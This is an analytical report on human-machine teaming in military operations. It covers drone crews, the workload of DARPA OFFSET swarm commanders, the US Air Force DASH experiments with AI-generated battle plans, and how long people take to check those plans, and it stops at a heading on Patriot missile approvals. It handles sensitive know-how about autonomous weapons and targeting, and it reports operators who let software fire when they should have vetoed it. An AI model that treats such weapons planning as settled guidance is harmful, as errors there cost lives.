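Nobody was in command of the drone crew. The navigator set limits, the photographer made requests, and the three crew members worked out what to do together. This is a fair model of a crew at work, but it leaves out the officer who is responsible for the result. Frost's operator-driven structure includes a superior, who was the bottleneck. But Frost's teams gained from settling in advance who did what, and a commander can do that, so the bottleneck is not a reason to remove command.

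If Hale gives the agent a standing role by assigning it both boats at the start of the night, she approves in advance a class of decisions she would otherwise make one at a time, so she has to think harder about the agent's limits. She might let it reroute the boats and inspect contacts as it sees fit, but require it to ask before leaving the pier uncovered and forbid it to use force without her consent. A human petty officer with the same job would fill gaps in these instructions from training and common sense, whereas the agent has only the written limits. Hale is responsible for what it does in situations they don't cover.

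Some military experts would set tighter limits. In a survey for *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), one comment was that autonomous teammates must monitor the situation and respond proactively, and another was that decisions on weapons, navigation or anything that could injure or kill must always have a human component. These are individual comments and don't show how widely either view is held. Taken literally, the second would rule out the Arizona pilot, which steered an aircraft. Both would allow an agent whose standing role is to watch and report, and such an agent could still have volunteered most of the information that the software crews did not get.

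The stakes were also different. The Arizona students earned ten dollars an hour, and a bad photograph lost them points, so they could safely let a teammate work unchecked. Some of MIT's operators did this with armed aircraft, and let the software fire when they should have used their veto. Roles reduce workload partly because each member stops watching the other's work, which is dangerous when a mistake can't be undone.

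### Language models in the crew

A current language model in the pilot's seat would understand most of what a hurried photographer types without a template. The experiment on beliefs suggests that this solves only part of the problem. The supposed computer in that experiment was a person with a perfect command of the language, yet the crews who believed they were working with a computer still planned less. An agent can be fluent enough to answer well without knowing that the photographer will need the altitude in 30 seconds.

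Most language-model systems that direct vehicles don't serve as crew members in this sense. Ji and colleagues' drone planner, for example, acted on an operator's request, which is an operator-driven structure in Frost's terms.

*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) tests an assistant that is closer to a crew member with a reporting role. The assistant uses a model that handles images and text to support people doing triage with a drone in a simulated disaster. Participants reported less workload with the assistant than without it and rated it highly for trust and clear communication. These ratings concern the information the assistant supplied, so they provide no evidence about letting it fly the drone. The trust and communication ratings also have no baseline, because the comparison condition had no assistant, human or artificial.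 Frost's design, which gave half of the participants a human teammate, would have shown whether people trusted the assistant more or less than a person in the same job.

An agent that volunteers information can also mislead several people at once, as can any flawed AI that a team uses as a shared source. This danger is the starting point for *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a study of drone teams in virtual reality. If three people judge independently and are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time. If all three take their answer from the same agent, the vote is only as accurate as the agent. Their confidence doesn't indicate whether they are right, so the study examines their brain signals as a safeguard.

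Suppose Hale's agent classifies the contact as a fishing boat and, unlike the Arizona pilot, promptly tells everyone who might need to know. Hale reads the report on her console, the guard at the gate hears it by radio, and the captain sees it on his phone. When Hale calls the captain to check, he agrees that it is a fishing boat, but she learns nothing new because he is relying on the same report.

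## One person and a hundred robots: DARPA's OFFSET swarm trials

Hale can follow what one agent is doing with two boats. If the airfield had a hundred drones and ground robots, she couldn't brief each one or read all their reports. She would have to give orders to groups and let software assign tasks to each vehicle. DARPA tested this in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which aimed to give small infantry units up to 250 uncrewed vehicles for missions in cities. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led one of the two teams. At the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Raytheon's team measured how hard its commanders were working.

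### Orders to a group

If Hale needs 20 seconds to instruct each vehicle, she can instruct eight in under three minutes, but a hundred would take her more than half an hour. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, describe this with a notation from computer science, in which effort that grows in proportion to the number of robots, n, is O(n). If she also has to coordinate the vehicles with each other, her effort may grow more like O(n²), because eight vehicles make 28 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Swarm designers hope for something near O(1), where a hundred vehicles take no more work than ten.

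They get closer to this by changing what the operator specifies. In OFFSET field tests described in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the operator marked regions of interest on a tablet. The vehicles communicated with each other and moved so that they spent time in each region in proportion to its priority. If Hale marked the pier as three times as important as the fence, the swarm would spend three times as long there, and she would never have to choose a vehicle. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites experiments in which workload did not change significantly with swarm size when people controlled the group as a whole.

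A swarm may do worse if its operator intervenes too soon, whereas the fan-out formula assumes that a vehicle does worse the longer its operator ignores it. Suppose Hale sends 30 drones to the pier and redirects them 20 seconds later, when half are still taking off. The drones then have to reorganize. Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone until it has settled. But it is hard for Hale to tell whether a swarm is still settling or is stuck.

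### Five drones in two clicks

Raytheon's system, Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics (CCAST), used cheap commercial machines. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) lists 44 ground robots and 139 small drones, the most expensive of which cost about $3,900. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. GPS positions could be off by up to five metres, so the team parked the vehicles five metres apart.

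The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, looked down on a "sand table", a three-dimensional miniature of the town, and used handheld controllers to turn or enlarge it. To search a hangar with this system, Hale would point at it on the table and request the surveillance tactic, in as few as two clicks. A tactic is a narrower version of the plays that IMPACT's operators called. A central program, the dispatcher, would pick the nearest suitable drones that were free: four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.

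Each drone plans its own route, flies over the rooftops and descends beside the building, sometimes to five metres above the ground. At Fort Campbell the drones looked for printed tags that stood for things such as entrances, explosives and hostile fighters. A drone that finished its search flew back to its launch point.

The opening moves took even less work because the team wrote a mission plan in advance and the commander only had to start each phase. Julie Adams, who studied the commanders, used the same quarterback comparison as the designers of play calling, according to Oregon State University.

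CCAST's vehicles decided less among themselves than the word "swarm" suggests. They planned their own routes, but the dispatcher usually assigned their tasks and relayed their positions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that "multi-robot system" is a more accurate term for Northrop Grumman's system, since swarm robotics usually means identical robots that follow rules inspired by biology.

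### When vehicles fail or lose contact

A vehicle that can't find a clear route stops and keeps looking for one. If it stays stuck, the commander can cancel its task or "nudge" it, which makes a drone climb before it plans again. A drone with a low battery flies home for a fresh one, and another drone can take over its task. Some of the hostile tags could "neutralise" a vehicle by Bluetooth. A neutralised drone flew back, landed, and stayed out of the mission until a team member walked through the launch zone to revive it.

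Most blockages were short. On 16 November, Brown and Adams recorded 195 in the first hour that lasted less than 30 seconds, and very few that lasted more than a minute. The commander had intervened early that day because important visitors were watching. Brown and Adams later simulated the same opening plan 20 times without the commander's extra orders, and an average of 203 blockages per run cleared within 30 seconds. The comparison is rough because the simulated drones could not be neutralised, but it suggests that most blockages would have cleared by themselves, as neglect benevolence predicts.

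Losing contact caused more trouble. All messages went through an LTE base station, like a mobile-phone mast, and each vehicle needed a line of sight to it. A drone behind a building could lose its connection, and two neighbouring drones couldn't exchange collision warnings unless both could reach the mast. Northrop Grumman's vehicles instead passed messages directly to one another. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 of them at the same exercise.

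CCAST assigned its whole fleet through the dispatcher, which made it a single point of failure. On 17 November the LTE network failed repeatedly over an hour and a half, and after every network restart the team had to restart the dispatcher and all the vehicles. An enemy could cause the same disruption by jamming the LTE mast.

A failed vehicle can also look like a spare one. Walker and colleagues found that vehicles listed as idle had often suffered a fault the commander didn't know about. If Hale's display shows 20 idle drones and six of them have failed, she will probably find out only when she needs them.

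### How many robots made a hundred

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, but the answer depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Real vehicles in CCAST's fleet | 183 |
| Most vehicles under one commander, including simulated ones | 226 |
| Real vehicles in the launch zone on 16 November | 91 |
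| Real vehicles deployed in the first 35 minutes | 74 |
| All vehicles deployed that day, including simulated ones | 103 |

CCAST showed simulated vehicles on the sand table beside the real ones and let the commander task them in the same way. But the simulated vehicles needed much less attention, because they never blocked each other or fell out of the sky, as some real drones did in the wind on 17 November. They made up nearly 30 of the hundred robots on 16 November, the single-commander shift that Adams and colleagues describe most fully. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* gives higher numbers, with 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. Of the shifts for which Adams and colleagues list numbers, only one had more than 118 real vehicles, and it had two commanders.

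None of these figures shows how many vehicles were moving at once. Many drones flew for a few minutes, then came back for a battery or because a tag had neutralised them. There is good evidence that one person can launch and redirect several dozen real vehicles over a couple of hours, but weaker evidence that one person can keep a hundred of them busy at once.

### When the commanders were overloaded

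The team's two commanders took turns. Adams and colleagues collected data in twelve shifts. Because of rain, four of these took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Software used these data to estimate the commander's cognitive, physical, speech and auditory workload. Every five seconds, it combined these estimates with a value for visual workload into an overall score, and counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

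Of 12,181 scores, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range. IEEE Spectrum's report on the research also gives 3 percent. That is about 31 minutes in 17 hours, but the minutes were clustered. During the visitors' 35 minutes on 16 November, 16 percent of the scores showed overload, compared with under 5 percent for the rest of the shift. The longest continuous spell, on the following day, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, long enough for the boat off Hale's pier to travel almost 1,600 metres.

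During that longest spell, the commander had only 30 vehicles, all simulated, and was trying to give them orders by hand while the system malfunctioned. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than a hundred simulated vehicles at work, and the scores stayed mostly in the normal range. In this case, at least, the faults caused more work than the number of vehicles did.

The commanders' own accounts agree. Both complained about having to select vehicles individually when they couldn't rely on the dispatcher. The dispatcher assigned real and simulated drones alike, so when people were standing in the launch zone, one commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could hurt someone. Steering a ground robot close enough to a tag to disarm it was also difficult. The commander recalled "flying blind" at one point, when the positions on the sand table were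 at least half a minute out of date.

The 3 percent figure could be too low. The commander's job is largely visual, but Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload because the eye tracker didn't fit with the headset. They instead used a fixed average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, so the scores could not show a burst of visual overload. The noise meter also kept failing, and they filled the gaps with random values around the average.

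It could also be too high, because stress raises the heart rate and the software counted stress partly as physical effort. Seconds before the launch on 16 November, the software estimated the commander's physical workload at above 60, though the commander rated it very low. Many of the peaks coincide with known problems, so the scores are more useful for showing when workload rose than how often it was excessive.

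### How much help the commanders had

One person was at the controls, but other team members ran the dispatcher, changed the batteries, revived the drones and watched for danger in the field. Adams's experimenter relayed radio messages. The commander also had the mission plan, which the team had tested in simulation.

More importantly, another team member told the commanders which plans and tactics to issue, such as surveillance of a particular building. The commanders still had to improvise, but they didn't have to decide alone what the swarm should do. Hale would have to judge whether the boat is a threat as well as send the drones, so she couldn't assume her limit would be the same as theirs.

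With only two commanders, the trials can show that the task is possible but not what share of soldiers could learn it, especially as both had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. One had a higher average workload than the other at Fort Campbell (49.6 against 43.0), but they commanded different shifts in different conditions, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from differences between the two people. No one tried the same mission with 20 vehicles or with an ordinary map for comparison.

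It is also unclear how well the missions went. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed them successfully, but Walker and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, say more cautiously that accomplishing even parts of the scenario was progress. On the last day, a commander ordered five drones to attack a fortified tag that needed several vehicles at once, and only one drone took off.

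### Swarms that grow and shrink

Vehicles constantly joined and left the swarm at Fort Campbell. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied such changes with 34 people online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through, and participants then had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

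When the swarm shrank by two drones, people tended to report the same or higher workload than when it had been the smaller size all along. When it grew by two or four, they reported the same or lower workload than with a constant swarm of the larger size. These differences were modest, and they faded when the swarm changed by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues conclude that effort lingers after a small reduction and that a large change "resets" the operator. A more mundane explanation is that people adjusted each rating from the previous one and started afresh when the next clip looked very different.

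Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers might use large changes in swarm size to shock operators out of lingering workload. This seems unwise, because accuracy fell when the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more. Participants also only had to watch, whereas at Fort Campbell a shrinking swarm could create work. On 16 November, the commander's highest workload score came while they were trying to find out whether returning drones had finished their jobs or been neutralised.

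### What a commander can know about a swarm

CCAST's display drew each group as a coloured cloud, denser where there were more vehicles, and kept the individual models small. It hid unimportant tags and showed how many vehicles were busy and idle. The commander touched a drone's model with a controller to see its battery, task and radio link. The design is reasonable, but Adams and colleagues didn't test the commanders' situation awareness, so we don't know how much they understood.

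*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer sand table with six drone pilots. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset, which showed the miniature town without blocking out the room, and supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. Three times in each seven-minute mission, the experimenters hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening and what would happen next.

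| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

With more drones, the pilots lost track of the vehicles much more than of the mission. They often rerouted the drones to finish the job sooner when they had five, but with 15 they mostly left the software alone until it raised an alarm. Output per drone also fell, which may be because the drones were running out of points to inspect, rather than because of poor supervision. There were only 532 points, and 15 drones covered about 480 of them.

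Six pilots are too few for precise conclusions. They were also responsible for each drone's safety, unlike a commander who can accept losing a few. One pilot said five drones would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it, and 15 was only for a simulator. Two suggested controlling the drones in groups, which CCAST already did.

Not knowing where drone 47 is matters less if Hale knows that the whole pier has been searched. But her knowledge of the mission depends on the vehicles' reports, and she can check only a few of them. CCAST's drones sent back labels instead of pictures to save bandwidth, and the team found live video of little use outdoors. Real doors and fighters are also harder to recognise than the printed tags were. If a hundred drones each report ten objects and are right 95 percent of the time, Hale's table will contain about 50 false labels.

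Spot checks wouldn't help much with faults either. If ten drones in a hundred have failed without raising an alarm, and she inspects five at random, she has a 58 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Totals, such as a count of new blockages, can mislead her too. In Brown and Adams's simulations before the exercise, the launch zone had the fewest separate blockages when congestion was worst, because each one lasted so long.

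A more useful display would show Hale what the swarm has failed to do. For the fuel pier, it might show that drones have photographed three of the four sides, that the newest picture is 40 seconds old, and that the drone on the seaward side hasn't reported since 02:14. She could then send another drone without knowing where the remaining 98 are.

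## AI-generated courses of action: the US Air Force DASH experiments

At Fort Campbell, a colleague told the two commanders which plans to issue. Since 2025, the US Air Force has been testing whether software can do much of that job. In a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), programmers write planning tools and military crews test them in simulated battles. In the third experiment, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

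### Three decisions out of thirteen

The crews are battle managers, who decide which aircraft go after which target, with what weapons and support, and change the plan as the battle develops. Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, explains in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that this is slow because a single job may need different weapons from two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support, and a data link.

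The Air Force has divided the work into steps that it can give to software one at a time. Its 2022 Transformational Model for Decision Advantage breaks C2 into 52 decisions and lists the information each one needs. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, 13 of the 52 belong to battle management, and each leads to the next. The model describes decisions and is not a program, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* calls it an AI. Each of the three 2025 experiments focused on one of the 13 steps.

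| Experiment | Step | What it decides | On Hale's console |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | Which actions against something are possible, permitted and desirable | The boat off the pier may be hostile. Hale may inspect it but not yet fire on it. |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match effectors | Which vehicle or weapon suits the action best | Boat 1, because it has a camera and is closest |
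| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | What else the action needs, and in what order | Boat 1 leaves now, Boat 2 covers the pier, Aircraft 3 relays the picture, and Boat 1 is back by 02:40. |

An "effector" is anything that can produce the desired effect, such as a missile, a radio jammer or a camera. In the Air Force's request for proposals for DASH 3, which BidNet Direct reproduces, the third step is to build a web of events around the chosen effector. The plan must include the supporting actions and where every participant ends up afterwards.

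### The first experiment

Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the wing that hosts the experiments, gives the official account of DASH 1 in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools. They then worked through similar scenarios with software that four companies and an Air Force team had written during the event. With the software, they made decisions seven times faster on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

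The crews always used the software second, so they may have been faster partly because they had practised. If half of them had started with the software, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software. The programmers also watched the crews and, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, sometimes asked airmen to explain the codenames in a chat log. Working this closely with users is a good way to build a useful tool, but it means the crews tested the software on the kind of battle its makers had just studied.

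### Two accounts of DASH 2

In the second experiment, six companies and an Air Force team wrote software that read each incoming order and ranked the available weapons from best to worst, often with reasons. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives the official results. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the series, described them differently to reporters that September.

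| | Official account | Claude's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time the software took | Under ten seconds | About eight seconds |
| Time people took | Not given | About 16 minutes |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as human teams | Ten, against three from people |
| Quality | Accuracy on par with people | Not all of the software's plans were viable |

The accounts agree only on the software's speed. Claude's figures of ten options and three differ by a factor of a little over three, while the official account says 30. Claude may have been describing one problem and the official account the whole event, in which two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

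Estimates of how much faster the software was than people also vary widely. Dividing the people's 16 minutes by the software's eight seconds gives a factor of 120. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares the time per plan instead and gets about 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Choosing between these figures would require knowing when each measurement started and stopped.

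The two statements about quality can both be true, because software can be "on par with people" and still produce many plans that would fail. Ohlund said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. If the crews were also wrong about three times in ten, the software matched them at the 70 percent rate. The 90 percent figure is only a projection, since a correction that fixes the errors in one scenario may not work as well in the next.

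Claude's example of a bad plan used an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, when the weapon's sensor might not find the target. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force hadn't given the software any weather data. A person would have thought of the weather without a prompt. On Hale's console, the equivalent might be a well-timed plan to identify the boat with a camera that works only in daylight. Breaking Defense points out that such errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

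### Ninety-seven percent against 48

DASH 3 gave crews from the United States, Canada and Britain an hour to solve a wider range of problems. They had to plan an airstrike, redirect aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Seven teams provided software. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 percent.

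The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, as Ohlund explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, so those numbers don't mean that battle managers get half their ordinary work wrong. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, spacecraft and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also put everyone under time pressure, which affected only the people. To let companies take part without security clearance, they replaced the classified data that crews normally use with unclassified approximations, so the participants had to work with unfamiliar figures even for weapons they knew.

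Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing before the experiment, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it, as is common with briefings. Ohlund said the computer retains the information.

But the best tool's developers had converted all the data to a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The crews would also have benefited from having their 20 pages turned into a searchable table. A third group, working by hand with the prepared data, would have shown how much of the 49-point gap came from planning ability and how much from quick access to the right data. If most of it came from access to the data, the Air Force could close much of the gap with a good reference screen.

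The 97 percent is also the score of the best tool, picked after the results were in. Picking a winner this way exaggerates how good it is, because luck has usually helped raise the top score. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and every plan had an 85 percent chance of being viable, the best score would average about 93 percent. Neither official results nor press reports give the other teams' scores or the number of plans behind the 97 percent, so the size of this effect in DASH 3 is unknown. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead over 48 percent, but testing the winning tool again on new problems would give a fairer estimate.

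DASH 3 didn't settle the problem with weather either. The simulator couldn't fully represent it, so human controllers announced effects such as a closed airfield. An announced closure is easier to handle than cloud that nobody has mentioned. Finney said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that weather was an important part of the experiment, whereas Ohlund told Henley that it wasn't a primary focus. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce, but a plan with no invented facts can still fail to account for cloud.

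### A machine alone is not a team

The headline comparison is between the best software and people working without it. In practice, a person has to read the software's plans, choose one and perhaps change it. They could do better than the software's 97 percent if they caught its remaining mistakes, or worse if they rejected good plans or picked a flawed one.

In its request for proposals, the Air Force planned to measure how fast and how accurately the person and the software decide together, how many opportunities they miss, and how confident the person is in the software's solution. The published figures for DASH 3 include none of these measurements.

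A plan can also be viable without being a good choice. If Hale sent both boats and all four aircraft to look at one fishing boat, the plan might well work, but it would leave the fence unwatched. A viability score measures how well a tool avoids plans that fail, but not how well it finds the one the captain would prefer.

The number of plans is an even weaker measure. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) warns planners against relying too much on quantitative metrics and cites the body counts Robert McNamara used in Vietnam. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 each. Many could differ only in details, such as one aircraft's route, so the 300 may contain only five or six different ideas.

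### How long checking takes

Claude expects that a person will have to check that the plans are viable for the foreseeable future. Neither he nor the official accounts give a time for this, so the estimate here is rough. Suppose Hale can either make three plans herself in 16 minutes, or receive ten from software in eight seconds and check them all. The last column applies the same checking times to the 300 options per problem that the most productive tools generated in DASH 2.

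| Time to check one plan | Total for ten plans, including eight seconds to generate them | Speed compared with planning by hand | Time to check 300 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 minute 48 seconds | 8.9 times faster | 50 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes 8 seconds | 3.1 times faster | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 10 minutes 8 seconds | 1.6 times faster | 5 hours |
| 95 seconds | 15 minutes 58 seconds | No faster | 7 hours 55 minutes |

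Once checking takes more than a few seconds per plan, it accounts for nearly all the time. Generating the ten plans in one second instead of eight would save Hale seven seconds, while a display that cut her checking time from 60 seconds to 30 per plan would save her five minutes. The estimate is slightly unfair to planning by hand, because people partly check a plan while making it, but her own plans might also need a second look.

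With 20 problems in an hour, she has three minutes for each, enough to spend 30 seconds on each of the software's six top-ranked options. No one would see the other 294. All six could share a flaw, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. If it ranks infrared weapons highly and has no information about the cloud, all six may use infrared weapons. If each option instead had an independent 70 percent chance of being viable, the chance that all six were flawed would be less than one in a thousand (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007).

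A strict ranking can also hide a choice that Hale should make. The request for proposals for DASH 2, also on BidNet Direct, calls for a partial ordering, in which some options have no rank relative to each other. If Boat 1 would reach the contact sooner and Aircraft 4 would leave the pier better defended, neither is better overall. A console could then show Hale the best option of each kind, which would be more useful than six versions of sending Boat 1. The request also calls for software that exposes uncertainties, gaps and conflicts.

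Having many options makes it less risky for her to be strict. With only two plans to choose from, checking a very accurate agent could lower her score, because she would reject more good plans than bad ones. Here the next plan is already on the list, so if she wrongly rejects one, she loses only the time it takes to read another. Suppose she again rejects 10 percent of good plans and 70 percent of bad ones. If 97 percent of a tool's plans are viable, the share of flawed plans among those she approves would fall from 3 percent to about 1 percent. If only 70 percent are viable, it would fall from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, which is still far too high for a missile.

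Formal rules, like those in some language-model planners, could do part of the checking. They could reject any plan that runs an aircraft out of fuel or uses an infrared weapon through cloud, if someone has written the relevant rules and supplied the weather data.

### People who can judge the plans

Major General Luke Cropsey, then in charge of the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argued for keeping the software's tasks narrow so that operators can sense what a result should look like. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he describes a "sweet point" between the complexity of the problem, people's ability to connect inputs to outputs, and their trust in the model.

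DASH 3 was deliberately set far from that point. The crews planned badly because they didn't know the ships, satellites and jammers well, and for the same reason they would have struggled to spot a plan that used the wrong jammer. The software helps most with unfamiliar problems, where people are least able to check it. The 48 percent is therefore evidence that people need help making plans, and also a reason to doubt how well they can check them.

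Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said after DASH 2 that he thinks first of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something. The software's wider range of options made him consider a satellite, which would put no crew at risk. But he told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. One remedy is to send each part of a plan to a specialist in the equipment it uses. This would improve the checking but make it slower, and the specialists would need to be available.

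Officials agree that a person will make the final decision, but people may do less of the work than this suggests. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a person "in the loop" helps to create the decision, while a person "on the loop" makes some final decisions after the computer has recommended, prioritised and sequenced the options. The National Academies use "on the loop" for software that acts without waiting for approval, so an officer told only that a system keeps a human on the loop can't tell whether Boat 1 waits for Hale's approval.

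### What participants said about trust

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen came to DASH 3 doubting that software could help with something as difficult and nuanced as a course of action. She told Henley that by the end she trusted it more, because some of its output was about an "80% solution" and gave the crew a good foundation to build from. Her trust was sensible because she had seen that the plans were incomplete and used them as drafts.

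She used 80 percent to describe how much of a plan was usable, whereas the 97 percent is a score for one tool, the share of its plans that were viable. Her description suggests that people still have a good deal of work to do after the software finishes, including finding out what the plan is missing.

Senior Airman Besner Carranza, who took part in DASH 2, said that it was difficult to take on many orders at once and that the interface helped him combine his own knowledge with information from the software. DefenseScoop adds that the reasons behind the rankings gave battle managers more confidence. Mohan liked how the tools came to fit his crew's way of working, but he saw them give inaccurate results and fail to recognise a message.

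These accounts are believable and come from people who know the job, but the Air Force chose the participants, and its press office collected several of the quotations. The participants had also spent up to two weeks with programmers who changed the software when they complained, which would make most people think better of it. As with the trust ratings at Jervis Bay, a record of which recommendations people accepted would be better evidence. Trust can also be very low. The War Zone describes a DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

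### Joining the steps together

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three steps in an experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). One company's software identified what the crew could act on, a second company's software matched weapons or sensors to it, and a third company's software built courses of action. A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory, called the "orchestrator", passed the data between them. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that Space Force members took part as operators for the first time.

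Captain Adam Sochia recalled that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but with the software completed five or six in that time, or roughly 8 to 12 minutes each. If the software took only seconds, as in the earlier experiments, people must have spent most of those minutes reading, checking and deciding. The fivefold or sixfold gain is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH 1, which also measured people and software together, and far below the 400-fold gain calculated for software alone. It may still overstate the software's benefit, because the team had also had a week's practice and the figure is only one team's recollection.

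Joining the steps creates more chances for error. If each step is right 97 percent of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, all three will be right 91 percent of the time (0.97³), and all 13 steps of battle management would be right 67 percent of the time (0.97¹³). These figures are illustrative, since real errors aren't independent and a later step may reveal an earlier mistake. But they show why a high score on one step is weak evidence that the finished plan is right. People could check the result of every step, but that would bring back much of the work the software had removed.

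The orchestrator also gave every company's software the same screen, so operators do not have to learn a new one each time. But the shared screen may make it harder to judge how much to trust each tool. If one tool handles weather well and another ignores it, Hale should rely on them differently, so the screen needs to show which tool produced the plan and that tool's known weaknesses.

Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the laboratory, said that crews submitted many more courses of action, and better ones, in the second week. By then the programmers had improved their tools and the crews had learned to use them, so the improvement has at least two causes. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, published in July, Ohlund said that the data analysis was unfinished and described only initial trends, including a large increase in speed.

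### Workload data without numbers

The next DASH took place in July 2026, and a member of the Space Force led the crew. In the scenario, the rules of engagement changed during the battle. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people perform military tasks, analysed the results. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* includes a photograph of them working on the operators' workload data on 22 July.

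The published conclusions are general. Frost said in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the data and direct observation show the same basic mental challenges in air and space operations, and that a well-designed team of people and software can free an operator's mental resources. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* also attributes the finding about air and space to the workload data. Neither article gives workload scores, the number of participants or a comparison between crews with and without the software. The same wing collected workload data in DASH 2, but the official account of that experiment gives no figures either.

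Even a large fall in workload would be hard to interpret on its own. Crews might feel less busy because the software had done the arithmetic for them, or because they had stopped checking its plans. To tell these apart, the 711th could plant a few flawed plans near the top of the ranking and record how many the crews approved, how long they looked at each, and how hard the work felt. Varying the length of the list from three plans to 300 would show whether more options lead to better choices. Much of the equipment for such a test exists, since the software the laboratory used in July already reports measurements from each run to crews and programmers in real time.

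Ohlund says future experiments will use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, and present problems with no perfect answer. Viability will be a much less useful score for those problems. If keeping the runway open puts the pier at risk, Hale's software could produce a hundred viable plans for protecting each, and she would still have to telephone the captain about which to protect.

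## Human approval of machine recommendations: Patriot in 2003 and AI-supported targeting in 2026

Officials who present planning software usually add that a person will make the final decision. This protects people only if that person is in a position to reject the machine's recommendation. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system reported incoming missiles. In February 2026, US forces hit a school in Iran that an AI-supported targeting system had processed as a military site. People took part in the decisions in both wars, but AI's role in the school strike is still unsettled.

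### How Patriot divides the decision

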